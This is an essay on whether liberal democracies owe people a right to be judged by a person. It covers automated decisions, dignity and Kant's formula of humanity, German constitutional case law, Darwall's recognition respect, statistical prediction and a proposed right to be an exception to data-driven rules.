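# The Right to Be Judged by a Person: Human Agency, Personhood and Automated Decisions in Liberal Democracies

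## What is an automated decision, and what would count as a human one?

The right to a human decision is a proposed legal and moral claim that a human being should make certain decisions about a person, or at least be available to remake them. Interest in it has grown as governments and companies leave more routine decisions to software, including those on welfare benefits, loans, job applications and bail. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a version of the right. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the right has a sound basis, especially when software would decide as well as a person or better.

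An automated decision is a decision about a particular person in which nobody exercises judgment on that person's case. In a human decision, somebody weighs the person's case and has the authority to settle it. The person judged is the one the decision is about and who bears its effects.

### Catherine Taylor's background check

The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), introduces the subject with a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. In this version, Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, fails an automated background check and loses her federal housing assistance, and the error is discovered only when one conscientious official looks into it. The real events went differently. Taylor sued the company that ran the check, and Judge Brian Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas set out the facts in his order in *Taylor v. Tenant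 Tracker Inc* (2011).

In April 2010 Catherine Taylor and her husband reached the top of a waiting list for rent vouchers and met an employee of the local housing authority, Wanda Taylor (no relation), for a compulsory check. The authority's report on Catherine, bought from a firm named Tenant Tracker, listed five criminal entries. Two belonged to a Chantel Taylor, convicted in Florida, whose name the firm's search had included as a possible alias. The other three belonged to a different Catherine Taylor, convicted in Illinois of theft, forgery and drug possession. Both offenders shared the applicant's date of birth. Wanda Taylor immediately doubted the name Chantel. She then read that the Illinois offender had "Troy" tattooed on her left ankle, checked the applicant's ankle, and wrote "no tattoo" in the margin. The authority approved the couple that day. They never received a voucher, but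 only because Catherine had since found a job that put the family over the income limit.

So nobody refused Taylor anything because of the software's mistake. By the definitions above, there was no automated decision, because the software supplied information and an official with the power to act on it weighed it and acted. The report carried a printed warning that subscribers should confirm matches against other identifying details, so the vendor was relying on someone like Wanda Taylor to check. The story provokes a reasonable fear about what could happen with a busier official, or none at all, but that did not happen here.

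### How software reaches a decision about a person

The simplest systems apply rules that people wrote in advance, such as refusing an application if household income exceeds the limit, or attaching a conviction record if the name and date of birth match. The software tests the applicant's details against each rule in turn. The same details always give the same result, and anyone who can read the rules can trace it. When such a system goes wrong, the cause is usually a crude rule or an incorrect entry. In *Broken Records*, a study of American background-checking firms, Yu and Dietrich (2012) blame many false matches on unsophisticated matching criteria and on firms' failure to use all the information they have. One of their cases is Samuel M. Jackson, who allegedly lost a job over a rape conviction from 1987, when he was four. The conviction belonged to Samuel L. Jackson, a 58-year-old who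 was in prison when the firm ran the report.

A machine-learning predictor works from examples instead. To build one for bail decisions, the designers choose an outcome found in old records, such as whether a defendant missed a court date, and collect thousands of past cases. The algorithm receives the inputs for each case (age, charge, earlier arrests) along with the outcome, and adjusts its settings until its outputs fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. Huq writes the finished product as a function, f(x), which takes the information on a person, x, and gives the category into which the system sorts them, y.

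The fitting method depends on the model's design. A random forest consists of thousands of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the old cases, and it returns the majority result. If 620 out of 1,000 trees put a new defendant with those who missed court, the forest predicts that the defendant will miss court. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. The weights start random, and after each training case the algorithm works backwards from the error to adjust them.

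The output of a predictive tool is a correlation. Huq cites a study of hip replacements in which such tools could identify the patients who would live long enough to benefit from surgery, but could not estimate how much it would help them, and so could not determine who should go first. Someone also has to decide how to act on a prediction. Setting the score above which a defendant stays in jail, for example, means choosing how many needless detentions to accept for each missed court date avoided.

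A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is also a neural network, but it was first trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then trained further to follow instructions. An agency doesn't need to train it on old benefit cases. It can write out its criteria in ordinary language, add the applicant's file and ask for a verdict. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, selects one, and repeats this until it has produced an answer, usually with reasons attached. Other software can then act on the answer and stop a payment. Because the selection normally involves some chance, the same file can get different answers on different runs. The model produces its reasons by the same process as the verdict, and they may not describe what led to the result, even if they read like a good official's letter.

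Huq (2020) saw machine decisions as limited to high-volume matters with plenty of historical data and a measurable outcome to predict, such as welfare, hiring and bail. He did not see machine learning as a substitute for judges in complex disputes that raise ethical questions. That limit is now less firm, because language models can produce an answer about what someone deserves as easily as one about a benefits form. How much weight such an answer should carry is a separate question, but an argument for human judges can no longer assume that software has nothing to contribute on ethical questions.

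### When the human judgment has to come

People are involved in all of these systems. Huq lists what they do in machine learning. Designers choose the type of algorithm and, in a neural network, the number of layers and how they connect. They also select, clean and label the training data, and tune the results. The data mostly record what human beings did, so past police assumptions about race can enter a model. Once the system is running, other people moderate its outputs and repair the data centres. Taken literally, a decision with "no human involvement" does not exist. But if any human contribution were enough to make a decision human, every machine decision would already satisfy the right.

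Huq argues that the right has content only if it requires human judgment after the system has encountered the individual and classified them. It is little comfort to the person now facing the machine that an engineer once calibrated it. He compares this difference in timing to the legal distinction between rules and standards. A numerical speed limit is a rule, fixed before anyone drives, while a duty to drive reasonably is a standard, and a court decides what it requires after the driver has acted.

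This seems right as a definition, and it would identify the same moment even if software came to design other software without any engineers. But it doesn't explain why the timing should matter, a question Huq himself presses. Without an answer, the demand for a human decision would be little more than an aesthetic preference. Taylor's ankle suggests the beginnings of one. Whoever writes a matching rule in advance is judging kinds of case and can provide only for the facts they thought of, whereas a person who judges afterwards can notice a fact that nobody anticipated.

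For a decision to count as human, a person must not only be involved at the right moment but also weigh the case and have the authority to act on their judgment. A clerk who reads a score off a screen and types it into a form is present at the right moment but exercises no judgment. A caseworker may study the file carefully and form a judgment, but it has no effect if they have no power to depart from the score.

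Real systems vary in how much of the decision they leave to a person. At one end, software refuses a loan application that nobody reads. In between, software makes a recommendation, as when a judge sees a risk score before setting bail or a caseworker confirms or rejects a proposed refusal. At the other end, a person decides and uses software to look things up, as Wanda Taylor did.

Systems that only sort people are hard to classify, but they matter a good deal in practice. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) examines systems that European governments use in migration and asylum, and finds that most of them assist officials or divide up their work without replacing them. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers scrutinised the riskier groups more closely. When campaigners challenged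 the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office dropped the tool before the case was heard.

The reply may have been accurate about the visas, but putting an applicant in the high-risk group was itself a decision with consequences for that applicant, and the tool made it before any official had weighed the case. A human decision can therefore contain an automated one. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in 2021, was similar but far worse. The software there did not take the final decision either, but according to Palmiotto, its risk assessments resulted in the accusations that put thousands of families into debt and led to the removal of more than a thousand children from their homes. She concludes that legal protection limited to "solely automated" decisions does not cover most of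 the systems in use.

### Dignity, agency and the rule of law

Arguments for the right to be judged by a person rely on a few broad terms, and Huq is impatient with such words. He cites a 2011 survey that found five different senses of "dignity" in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices alone, and he quotes Schopenhauer, who thought moralists used the word to hide their lack of a real foundation. His complaint is fair but limited, and it is a reason to define these terms before turning to the arguments.

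Agency is the capacity to act for reasons. It matters for both the applicant and the official, because Catherine Taylor could explain herself and Wanda Taylor could act on the explanation. Rational autonomy also requires the capacity to step back from impulse, weigh reasons and act on one's own judgment. Personhood is the status of a being who can give and respond to reasons and to whom others therefore owe respect. Dignity is a person's worth or standing, which makes it wrong for others to treat them merely as an object. A refusal does not in itself violate dignity, since most housing authorities have more applicants than vouchers and have to refuse some people.

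The rule of law is government through public, clear, general rules that officials actually apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised June 2026) describes it as one liberal ideal among several, alongside democracy, human rights and social justice. Thin versions of the ideal concern only the form of the law and the procedures for applying it. The best-known list of requirements comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that laws should be general, public, prospective, intelligible, consistent, practicable and stable, and that official conduct should match the announced law, a requirement he called congruence. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks this list needs a companion list of procedures. The usual candidates include an impartial tribunal, a chance to challenge the evidence, and reasons that respond to what the parties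 argued.

Thick versions of the rule of law also set requirements for the content of laws, most often that they respect human rights. The British judge Tom Bingham argued that a state cannot persecute a minority and still observe the rule of law, even if it scrupulously follows its own statutes. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought this view conflates the rule of law with justice, which he considered a separate virtue of legal systems.

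The choice between versions of the rule of law affects the case for human judges. None of Fuller's eight principles mentions a human official, and fixed-rule software might satisfy several of them fairly well. The procedural list is harder to satisfy without a human official. Huq, who ultimately does not support the right, grants that it is difficult to make sense of a "hearing" with no natural person there to listen or read.

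All this is part of liberal democratic constitutionalism, in which law and individual rights limit the government, and the government answers to citizens who are equals.

### Better decisions, or a claim whatever the outcome

People who insist that a person should decide may mean that human decisions are better, with fewer mistakes and fewer undeserved refusals. Or they may mean that being judged by a person matters whatever the outcome. They often mean both and switch between them, even though the two claims need different kinds of support.

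The claim about outcomes depends on evidence, which can change with the technology. Wanda Taylor caught an error that the software had made. But the next afternoon Tenant Tracker reran its search with more identifying details from the housing authority, and the new report showed no criminal history. Better data would have made her correction unnecessary. Anyone who cares only about outcomes should want the decision made by whoever or whatever makes fewer mistakes, and on some tasks that will be the machine.

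Better software would not refute the claim about process, but the law that Taylor invoked gives it little support. She was visibly upset at the meeting, where she had to answer whether she was a registered sex offender, and she had been through such mix-ups before. Judge Miller held that she suffered no damage in explaining who she was, since the authority had approved her family. The Eighth Circuit, in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc* (2013), rejected her appeal on the ground that a brief episode of frustration and unhappiness did not amount to "actual damages" under the credit-reporting statute. That ruling is narrow, and Taylor was complaining about the false accusation, not the lack of a human judge, since she had a good one. Still, once the authority had reached the right outcome, the courts found nothing to compensate.

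The two claims are hardest to tell apart when someone asks to be heard. Huq distinguishes wanting to correct a fact or plead for an exception, which aims at a different result, from simply wanting to take part, even if the result were certain to stay the same. Suppose a person and a machine would reach the same verdict in every case, at the same cost and speed. Someone who would still choose the person is making the claim about process, and has to say what the person adds. The most common answer is respect for human dignity.

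## Does respect for human dignity require a human decision-maker?

The argument from dignity has four steps.

1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. An automated decision processes a person as data, and at no point does anybody recognise them as a person.
3. To process someone in this way is to treat them as a mere object.
4. So an automated decision wrongs the person judged, even when its result is correct.

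People who use the argument tend to leave out step 3, where most of the difficulty lies. The conclusion is also broader than most of them would want, since it implies that a tax office wrongs a taxpayer even when its software pays her full refund overnight.

In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) argue more cautiously that predictive systems can violate dignity if sorting people into ready-made categories based on group statistics reduces a person to an object. They add that Article 22 of the GDPR was originally meant to protect people from such treatment.

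### Kant and Dürig

The ban on treating people as objects goes back to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he gave several versions of what he took to be the supreme principle of morality. In one, known as the formula of humanity, he wrote that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in anyone else, always also as an end and never simply as a means. Ulgen explains in *AI and the Crisis of the Self* that human beings have this claim because they can reason, make rules and abide by them.

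The word "simply" matters. A patient uses a surgeon as a means of getting well, and this is fine because the surgeon has agreed to it. Kant's example of the wrong kind of use is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he won't keep. The lender cannot agree to this, because the deception only works if the lender doesn't know about it.

A housing authority that rejects an applicant by software usually isn't using the applicant for anything. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, borrow a classification of dignity violations from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal: humiliation (leaving someone helpless or insignificant), instrumentalisation (treating someone as exchangeable and merely a means), and treating what a person has to offer as superfluous. They class the mass collection of data for advertising as instrumentalisation, but opaque and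 biased algorithmic decisions as humiliation. If an automated refusal wrongs the applicant, then, it does so more by ignoring them than by using them, and Kant's formula against treating people merely as means gives less guidance on that.

Kant also separated the formula of humanity from the idea of dignity more than lawyers now do. According to *On the Dignity of Man in Kant* (von der Pfordten, 2009), the *Groundwork* does not attach dignity to the formula, and Kant's later book on the philosophy of law does not discuss dignity at all. Kant introduces dignity in the *Groundwork* when he imagines a community of rational beings who make their own laws. He writes there that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a being with dignity has no equivalent.

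The German constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig joined the two ideas in 1956. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable but does not define it. Dürig proposed to define dignity by its violation, which occurs when someone degrades an actual human being to an object, a mere means, or a replaceable quantity. Lawyers call this the object formula. Defining dignity negatively made sense to people who had lived under the Nazi state and could list its violations of dignity.

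### How the German court uses the formula

*Zum Menschenwuerdesatz des Grundgesetzes* (2017), a German paper on the dignity clause, traces the object metaphor through the Federal Constitutional Court's decisions from 1969 onward. That year the court ruled on the Microcensus, a compulsory household survey that included questions about holiday trips. It said the state would violate dignity if it registered and catalogued someone's whole personality, even anonymously, as though the person were a thing to be inventoried. The court held that the holiday questions did not go that far and upheld the survey.

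A year later the court weakened the formula in a case about a law that let the intelligence services tap telephones in secret. The majority remarked that people are often mere objects of social circumstances and of the law, which they must obey whether it suits them or not, so the formula could only indicate a direction. For the majority, treatment violated dignity only if it called into question a person's status as a subject or arbitrarily disregarded their dignity, and also expressed contempt. Three judges dissented, arguing that the state must not treat anyone impersonally, like a thing, even with good intentions, or deal with people simply by official order.

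That disagreement matters for automated decisions because officials who install a scoring system seldom feel contempt for the applicants. They will hardly ever violate anyone's dignity if a violation requires contempt, but if impersonal treatment is enough, both they and the staff of any tax office will do so routinely.

In later cases the court still asked whether a measure called a person's quality as a subject into question, but it no longer required the measure to show contempt. In the *Life imprisonment* case of 1977, a trial court had argued that a mandatory life sentence with no prospect of return to society reduced the criminal to an object. The constitutional judges agreed that the state may not make an offender a mere object of crime prevention, but they upheld life sentences on condition that the prisoner keeps a real chance of release. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment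 of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2004) concerned hidden microphones in suspects' homes. The judges held that being the target of an investigation does not in itself violate dignity, but that eavesdropping on the innermost core of private life always does. They added that suspects must be able to speak freely with a defence lawyer, because otherwise they could become mere objects of the proceedings.

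The best-known application is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a scare over Frankfurt in 2003, parliament had authorised the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people on the ground. The court struck down the law because the passengers and crew would have no influence over what happened to them, and the state would be killing them as a means of saving others. The court held that this violated their dignity even if they would probably have died anyway. But it found no violation in shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, since holding people responsible for what they have chosen to do treats them as subjects.

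Under that law, only the defence minister, or another member of the government standing in, could give the order to fire. The court's most famous dignity ruling therefore condemned a decision reserved for a human, which shows that having a person decide does not guarantee that people won't be treated as objects. The ruling on the attackers also shows that the state can do something terrible to a person without treating them as an object, provided it is responding to their own choices. By that standard, whether an automated refusal treats an applicant as an object would depend on whether anything the applicant did or said could have changed it.

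Critics doubt that the formula can settle such questions. In the 2001 FAZ newspaper essay *Grosse Wuerde kleine Muenze* (roughly "great dignity, small change"), the constitutional lawyer Horst Dreier observed that appeals to dignity had become commonplace and that Dürig's formula did little to restrain them. *Biotechnology and the Guarantee of Human Dignity* similarly criticizes German debates on biotechnology, where people played dignity as the "highest card", making it impossible to weigh goals and interests against one another. Orwat and colleagues, who would like to apply the formula to software, concede that nobody has worked out criteria for when a system breaches it. The Federal Constitutional Court itself says that each case has to be considered individually.

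Some of this vagueness may be unavoidable, but the definition has serious consequences, because German courts may not balance dignity against anything else. In the surveillance case, the judges refused to weigh it even against prosecuting very grave crimes. If automated refusals violated dignity in this sense, no reduction in cost, delay or error could justify them. That is a good reason to define violations of dignity narrowly, and to doubt that processing someone's data is enough to count as one.

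### Can only a person give recognition?

In "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect from recognition respect. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or abilities, and people earn it in different degrees. Recognition respect means deliberating in a way that treats the fact that someone is a person as a reason that limits what one may do to them. A judge who finds a burglar contemptible has little appraisal respect for him, but still owes him the recognition respect of a proper trial.

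Darwall went further in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If someone is standing on your foot, you or any bystander could point out that your pain is bad and that moving would end it. You can also demand that they get off, because it's your foot. On Darwall's account, the person respects you partly by accepting that you have the authority to make that demand and that they are accountable to you for meeting it.

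Software can satisfy the 1977 account better than one might expect, because its designers can build in limits that reflect what they owe to persons. For instance, they can ensure that the system never cuts anyone's income below subsistence and never stops a payment without notice. The system's decisions then reflect someone's deliberation about persons. But the respect comes from the designers, who gave it to applicants in general before meeting any of them.

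The 2006 account is harder for software to satisfy. Accepting a demand as binding requires agency, and a credit-scoring model has none. A language model can at least write that the applicant is right and deserves an explanation, but writing this doesn't commit it to anything. The organization using it could replace the model the next day without anyone breaking a promise.

Even if only a person can give recognition respect, at least for now, a decision made without it isn't necessarily disrespectful. The absence of recognition is a wrong only if somebody owed it. A farmer who loses his crop to hail receives no recognition, but he hasn't been insulted either. A city may let a lottery decide which children get places at a popular school precisely because the children have equal claims.

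Ulgen makes two demands similar to Darwall's: that people be recognised as reasoning agents, and that their treatment not diminish their capacity to reason and choose. One of her examples is the summer of 2020, when the pandemic stopped students from sitting their exams and algorithms worked out grades from past performance. She objects that this reduced students to statistics without any human judgment. The students had a grievance, but much of it, by Ulgen's own account, was that the grades were biased and unfair, so the example doesn't isolate the claim about dignity. Isolating it requires imagining a student whose calculated grade is exactly the one she would have earned. She may still reasonably feel cheated, since she never got the chance to earn it. But her complaint is that she missed the exam, and she would have the same complaint if a teacher had guessed her grade from the same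 figures.

### Paper offices

Officials treated people as entries on forms long before they had computers. The German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* (1922) contains the classic account of bureaucracy, thought it worked best when officials decided "without regard for persons" and kept love and hatred out of their work. He saw this as both an achievement and a loss. An official who looks only at the form cannot give special treatment to the son of an important man. Ulgen notes that the Romans used the word *dignitas* to set people of rank apart. An office that ignores rank respects people in a way that a kindly patron does not.

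Files could also serve the worst purposes when people were in charge at every stage. Between 1939 and 1941, psychiatrists working for the Nazi killing programme decided which asylum patients would die, usually without seeing them, by marking copies of a registration form with a red plus for death or a blue minus for life. Qualified people with the power to decide read every form, yet they completely failed to recognise the patients as persons.

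The second step of the argument therefore describes something that happens in all kinds of offices. Orwat and colleagues accept that people who decide from personal data also treat individuals as numbers. They say full automation is distinctive because the system usually considers no further information about the person or their situation. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. Wanda Taylor could look up from her report at the applicant's ankle because the applicant was in front of her. But a clerk who has to follow the score cannot act on what he sees, and a language model can read a three-page letter that would never have fitted on the old form. Designers of automated systems have to provide deliberately for the attention that paper offices often allowed by accident.

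### Huq's objections

Huq first objects to the word "dignity". The 2011 survey found five senses of it in US Supreme Court opinions: the status of institutions, equality, liberty, personal integrity and collective virtue. An argument that switches between these senses can support almost any conclusion. He thinks the word becomes useful only when a fuller theory gives it a specific meaning, and he mentions two such theories. Martha Nussbaum explains dignity through the capabilities people need to live well. Waldron draws on the history of human rights law, where he finds a rejection of certain kinds of social ranking. Huq sees neither theory as obviously relevant to algorithms.

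He is right that the argument needs a theory of dignity, but he may underestimate the relevance of Waldron's. Scoring people is a way of ranking them, although having a low credit score is very different from belonging to a lower caste. Darwall's theory fits better because it specifies what people are owed (acceptance of their authority to make demands) and therefore what an institution might fail to give them. If the argument relies on Darwall's theory, the other senses of "dignity" in American case law do not weaken it.

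Huq's second objection is harder to answer. He thinks a human decision-maker may often show less respect for personhood than a machine, contrary to what people who argue from dignity assume. In welfare offices and criminal courts, which handle cases in bulk, the official may rank someone in a hurry. The person judged has to watch a powerful stranger discuss and evaluate their flaws, with a degree of publicity that a machine would avoid. The official may also dislike them, perhaps out of prejudice. An impersonal system that passes no comment might do less harm to their self-respect.

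One reply is that a hostile official breaches a duty of respect, which doesn't show that the duty is absent. That is true, but it's little help to someone who must choose between a contemptuous caseworker and a web form. A person applying for benefits after a breakdown may sensibly prefer the form, though it would take surveys and experiments to find out how often people feel that way. But a right to a human decision is a claim that its holder can decline to use. Huq's case therefore counts heavily against forcing everyone to appear before an official, but much less against letting people ask for one, provided that asking doesn't disadvantage them.

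Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may pass, and that what we find dehumanising may seem merely sensible to our children. He could well be partly right, since customs of respect do change. Few people now take offence at being served by a cash machine. But people can also get used to real wrongs, as they did to inherited rank, so predicting what our children will tolerate does not tell us whether they should tolerate it.

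### The institution's duty

These replies make most sense if the wrong lies with the institution. A housing authority, unlike its software, has a duty to respect the people it decides about. It breaches that duty if it arranges its work so that nobody attends to them. It could do the same with a call centre whose staff have no power to change anything. But it could rely heavily on software without breaching the duty, if somebody with authority will consider what an applicant has to say and act on it.

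On this view, step 3 has to be changed to the claim that an institution treats a person as a mere object when it exercises serious power over them and leaves nobody to attend to them if they have something to say about it. The German cases fit this version better than the original. The airline passengers could do nothing to affect the order to fire, a prisoner with no prospect of release has no reason to change, and an accused person who cannot talk to a lawyer cannot mount much of a defence.

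A critic could ask why a person must be the one to attend to people's objections. A language model could read every objection, ask follow-up questions and reverse mistaken refusals, more patiently than most staff. If attending to people only means taking in what they say and correcting the result where the facts require it, software can do it, and an appeal to dignity adds nothing to the usual reasons for making accurate decisions.

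Suppose, though, that an agency wrongly accuses a woman of fraud. Its software later finds the error, repays her and sends a well-written apology that nobody at the agency has read. Nobody has apologised to her or accepted that she was entitled to complain about what the agency did. That acceptance is what Darwall means by recognition, and better software would not provide it.

The example also suggests that the claim is strong when a decision passes judgment on a person. An accusation of fraud does this, but refusing a parking permit because the street is full does not. Aizenberg and van den Hoven distinguish the goal of an activity from the human practice around it. A university could let an algorithm recommend courses, and it might do so very well, but students also go to an adviser for encouragement and for the relationship. With most permits and refunds, only the goal matters. Someone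 who is accused has a reason to want a person there who can hear their reply.

So the argument from dignity supports the claim that when an institution uses serious power against someone, a person with the authority to change the decision must be available to hear them. It does not show that a human must make every decision about a person. The institution may let software decide first, and people who prefer the machine's decision may decline a hearing. But the institution must tell them what was held against them, since they cannot object to criteria they don't know. When a decision accuses someone of wrongdoing, there is a good case for having a person hear them before it takes effect, because an accusation can cause harm long before anyone considers an appeal.

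## Does judging people by statistical prediction deny their individuality and autonomy?

A statistical prediction about one person comes from the records of other people. Suppose a lender uses a model and refuses a young man a loan because borrowers with his income, age and postcode have often defaulted. He may object on grounds of individuality that he has never missed a payment and that the lender is holding other people's defaults against him. He may also object on grounds of rational autonomy that whether he repays this loan is up to him, whatever people like him have done. Geddes (2022) combines these objections when she writes that algorithms infer a person's future autonomy from the past behaviour of their statistical peers. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions rely too much on facts that can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. A lender can count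 missed payments, but its model may not include the reason someone missed them, such as nursing a dying parent.

People also generalise when they judge each other. *Differences That Make a Difference*, a paper on profiling, describes an ambitious young woman whose prospective employer worries that women leave jobs to raise children. She may say, "Don't judge me by my group!" But the paper also describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking. A doctor prescribes a drug because it helped other patients, and a judge setting bail remembers earlier defendants who had no fixed address and disappeared. If all generalising wronged people, human judges would wrong them constantly, and a right to a human decision would not solve the problem. So the argument that statistical prediction denies individuality needs an account of treating people as individuals that still allows some generalisation.

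### What treating someone as an individual requires

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that you treat someone as an individual if and only if all the relevant information reasonably available to you, statistical or otherwise, informs how you treat them. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, test this definition with the case of a head of admissions who discards Muhammad's college application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. The definition can explain what went wrong, since the head of admissions ignored better evidence about Muhammad in the application.

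A machine often meets his definition better than an official does. A model that takes in two hundred facts about an applicant may use more of the available information than an official with ten minutes for the file. But information that an agency could get with a phone call is also reasonably available, and an agency that never asks for it does not meet the definition.

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson objects that this definition reduces a particular way of mistreating people to a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence. A weather forecaster who ignores half her readings breaches that duty too, but she hasn't failed to treat anyone as an individual. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he argues that treating people as individuals permits generalising but requires recognition respect (Darwall's term) for a morally important property of persons, which he explains through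 autonomy. David Wasserman, who holds a similar view, would say that the head of admissions ignored Muhammad's capacity "to diverge from his associates or from his past".

This still allows many uses of prediction. Suppose an insurer estimates that 30 in every 100 drivers under 21 will have an accident. The estimate leaves each of them free to drive carefully, and a higher premium only spreads the expected cost. If the state took away all 100 licences on the same evidence, it would be treating 100 people's choices as already made. Whether a prediction denies anyone's autonomy therefore depends largely on what the institution does with it. A judge who jails a defendant on a hunch that he will flee also treats his choice as already made, just as a judge who relies on a score does.

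Munch and Knudsen doubt that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy. Wrongfully locking someone up disregards their autonomy, but it need not disregard their individuality. They suggest that treating people as individuals means taking notice of their agency, which is the beliefs, desires and intentions behind what they do. Judging someone purely by a social category doesn't do this, because the category doesn't show what they intend. The young borrower's postcode doesn't show what he intends either, but a letter explaining how he plans to repay does. Munch and Knudsen accept an odd consequence of their account, which is that it can be a mistake to treat people only as individuals when they act as members of a group, as strikers sometimes do.

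### Huq on prediction and blame

Huq considers whether any of this could support a right to an individualised decision made by a human. His main reply is that such a right assumes that humans judge people individually and machines don't, but neither is necessarily true. Designers can give software evidence about the particular person, and an official can decide purely on statistics. He also points out that treating everyone alike can be fair, as when a country drafts people for military service under one general rule.

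He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that people use individual evidence and machines use only statistics, and he still sees no obvious objection to statistical predictions. Legislatures rely on evidence about whole populations when they require seatbelts or school vaccinations, and he asks why bail and parole should be different. But a seatbelt law places a small burden on everyone, while detention based on a statistical prediction takes away one person's liberty because of what other people did. The comparison shows that statistics can be good evidence, but not that they are enough to justify every burden on a person.

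Findings about the past are harder for him, and he explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from those odds that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend perhaps has a problem with her eyesight. Only the friend's belief depended on what the screen actually showed.

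The same difference matters when an agency accuses a claimant of fraud. If the only evidence is that nine in ten claimants with her profile cheat, that evidence would be the same whether or not she cheated. Huq accepts that such evidence is a poor basis for deterrence, because people have little reason to behave well if their behaviour has no effect on whether they are punished. But he says deterrence is the state's interest and gives the individual no ground for complaint.

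That seems too hasty, because an honest claimant has her own reason to object to an accusation that nothing she did could have prevented, whether or not the accusation deters anyone else. Huq does allow that blame may also need evidence tied to the facts, and that machines may be ill suited to assigning blame. Still, on this ground the claimant can demand only evidence about her own conduct. If software found a forged payslip in her file, the accusation would rest on something she had done, and this particular objection would no longer apply.

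### Systems that people could reasonably endorse

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, also start from autonomy, but ask whether the people subject to a system could accept it. Their Reasonable Endorsement Test, which draws on Kant, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, permits an action only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. Reasonable people accept burdens under fair terms of cooperation, so a teacher can't reasonably reject every assessment that might lead to her dismissal.

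The main example is IMPACT, which Washington, DC used to assess its schoolteachers. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent in 2010 and 5 per cent in 2011. Much of the score came from a value-added model, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' annual test results. One fourth-grade teacher, Alyson Perschke, did so well in classroom observations that evaluators asked to film her as an example to others, but her value-added score that year lowered her overall rating to average.

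The test's first factor is reliability. The American Statistical Association has warned that most studies attribute only 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores to teachers, and that the resulting rankings are unstable. The second factor is responsibility. Even a system that measured learning perfectly would wrong a teacher whose pupils did badly because the classroom had no air conditioning. High stakes make both problems worse. Teachers might accept the same scores as private feedback, but not as grounds for dismissal. Finally, Rubel and colleagues consider whether some people bear a heavier burden than others, since the low scores probably fell more heavily on teachers in poor districts, where more of the staff belonged to minorities.

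They apply the same reasoning to COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. A Wisconsin judge consulted it before sending Eric Loomis to prison for six years. Researchers associated with the developer put its accuracy at about 68 per cent. Its questionnaire asks how old the defendant was when his parents separated and whether a parent had a drinking problem. A defendant might reasonably agree to answer such questions if the answers help to decide what treatment he gets, but he has much less reason to agree if they may lengthen his sentence.

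This account usefully explains how an accurate system can still wrong someone, but it gives no special support to human decision-makers. A head teacher who fires teachers for having poor pupils also fails the test, and teachers might reasonably prefer a reliable algorithm to a head who rewards favourites. The test also depends heavily on what people can reasonably be held responsible for, and Rubel and colleagues admit that they have no general account of this because it varies so much between fields.

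### The right to be an exception

Even a system that most people could endorse will fail some of them. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a right for these people. Designers usually train and evaluate models for average performance, so a model can do well overall but badly for a particular person. Its training data may contain too few cases like hers or come from a different population. The model may also be too simple to capture the pattern that matters, or its inputs may omit the decisive fact, a problem known as partial observability.

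The right limits when a decision-maker may apply the rule to someone:

1. Work out how much harm each possible decision would do to the person judged.
2. Ask how individualised the rule is, meaning how much relevant information about this person it uses and whether the training data included similar cases.
3. Ask how much uncertainty remains. Some of it is epistemic, which means that more information would reduce it. Some is aleatoric, which means that no information available at the time could remove it.
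4. Inflict the harm only if the rule is individualised and certain enough to justify it. Otherwise choose the less harmful option.

To see what the right to be judged by a person is for, suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications for emergency rent support. Its rules exclude people whose savings exceed a limit, not counting money they cannot access. The agency's software records the balance of each account but not whether the applicant can access the money. Two hundred applicants qualify only because they cannot access their savings, which a violent partner controls or a court has frozen. The software refuses 160 of them and approves the other 40 only because outdated bank records show a lower balance.

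| Applicants | Number | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings out of reach | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 240 | 2.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

The agency can truthfully report an error rate of 4 per cent. At that rate the software would have made 8 mistakes about the 200, but it made 160. The agency's statisticians can't discover this from its data, because the software never recorded the fact that distinguishes the 200. The overall error rate can be low, and the scores well calibrated, even when the software is wrong about most people in a small group.

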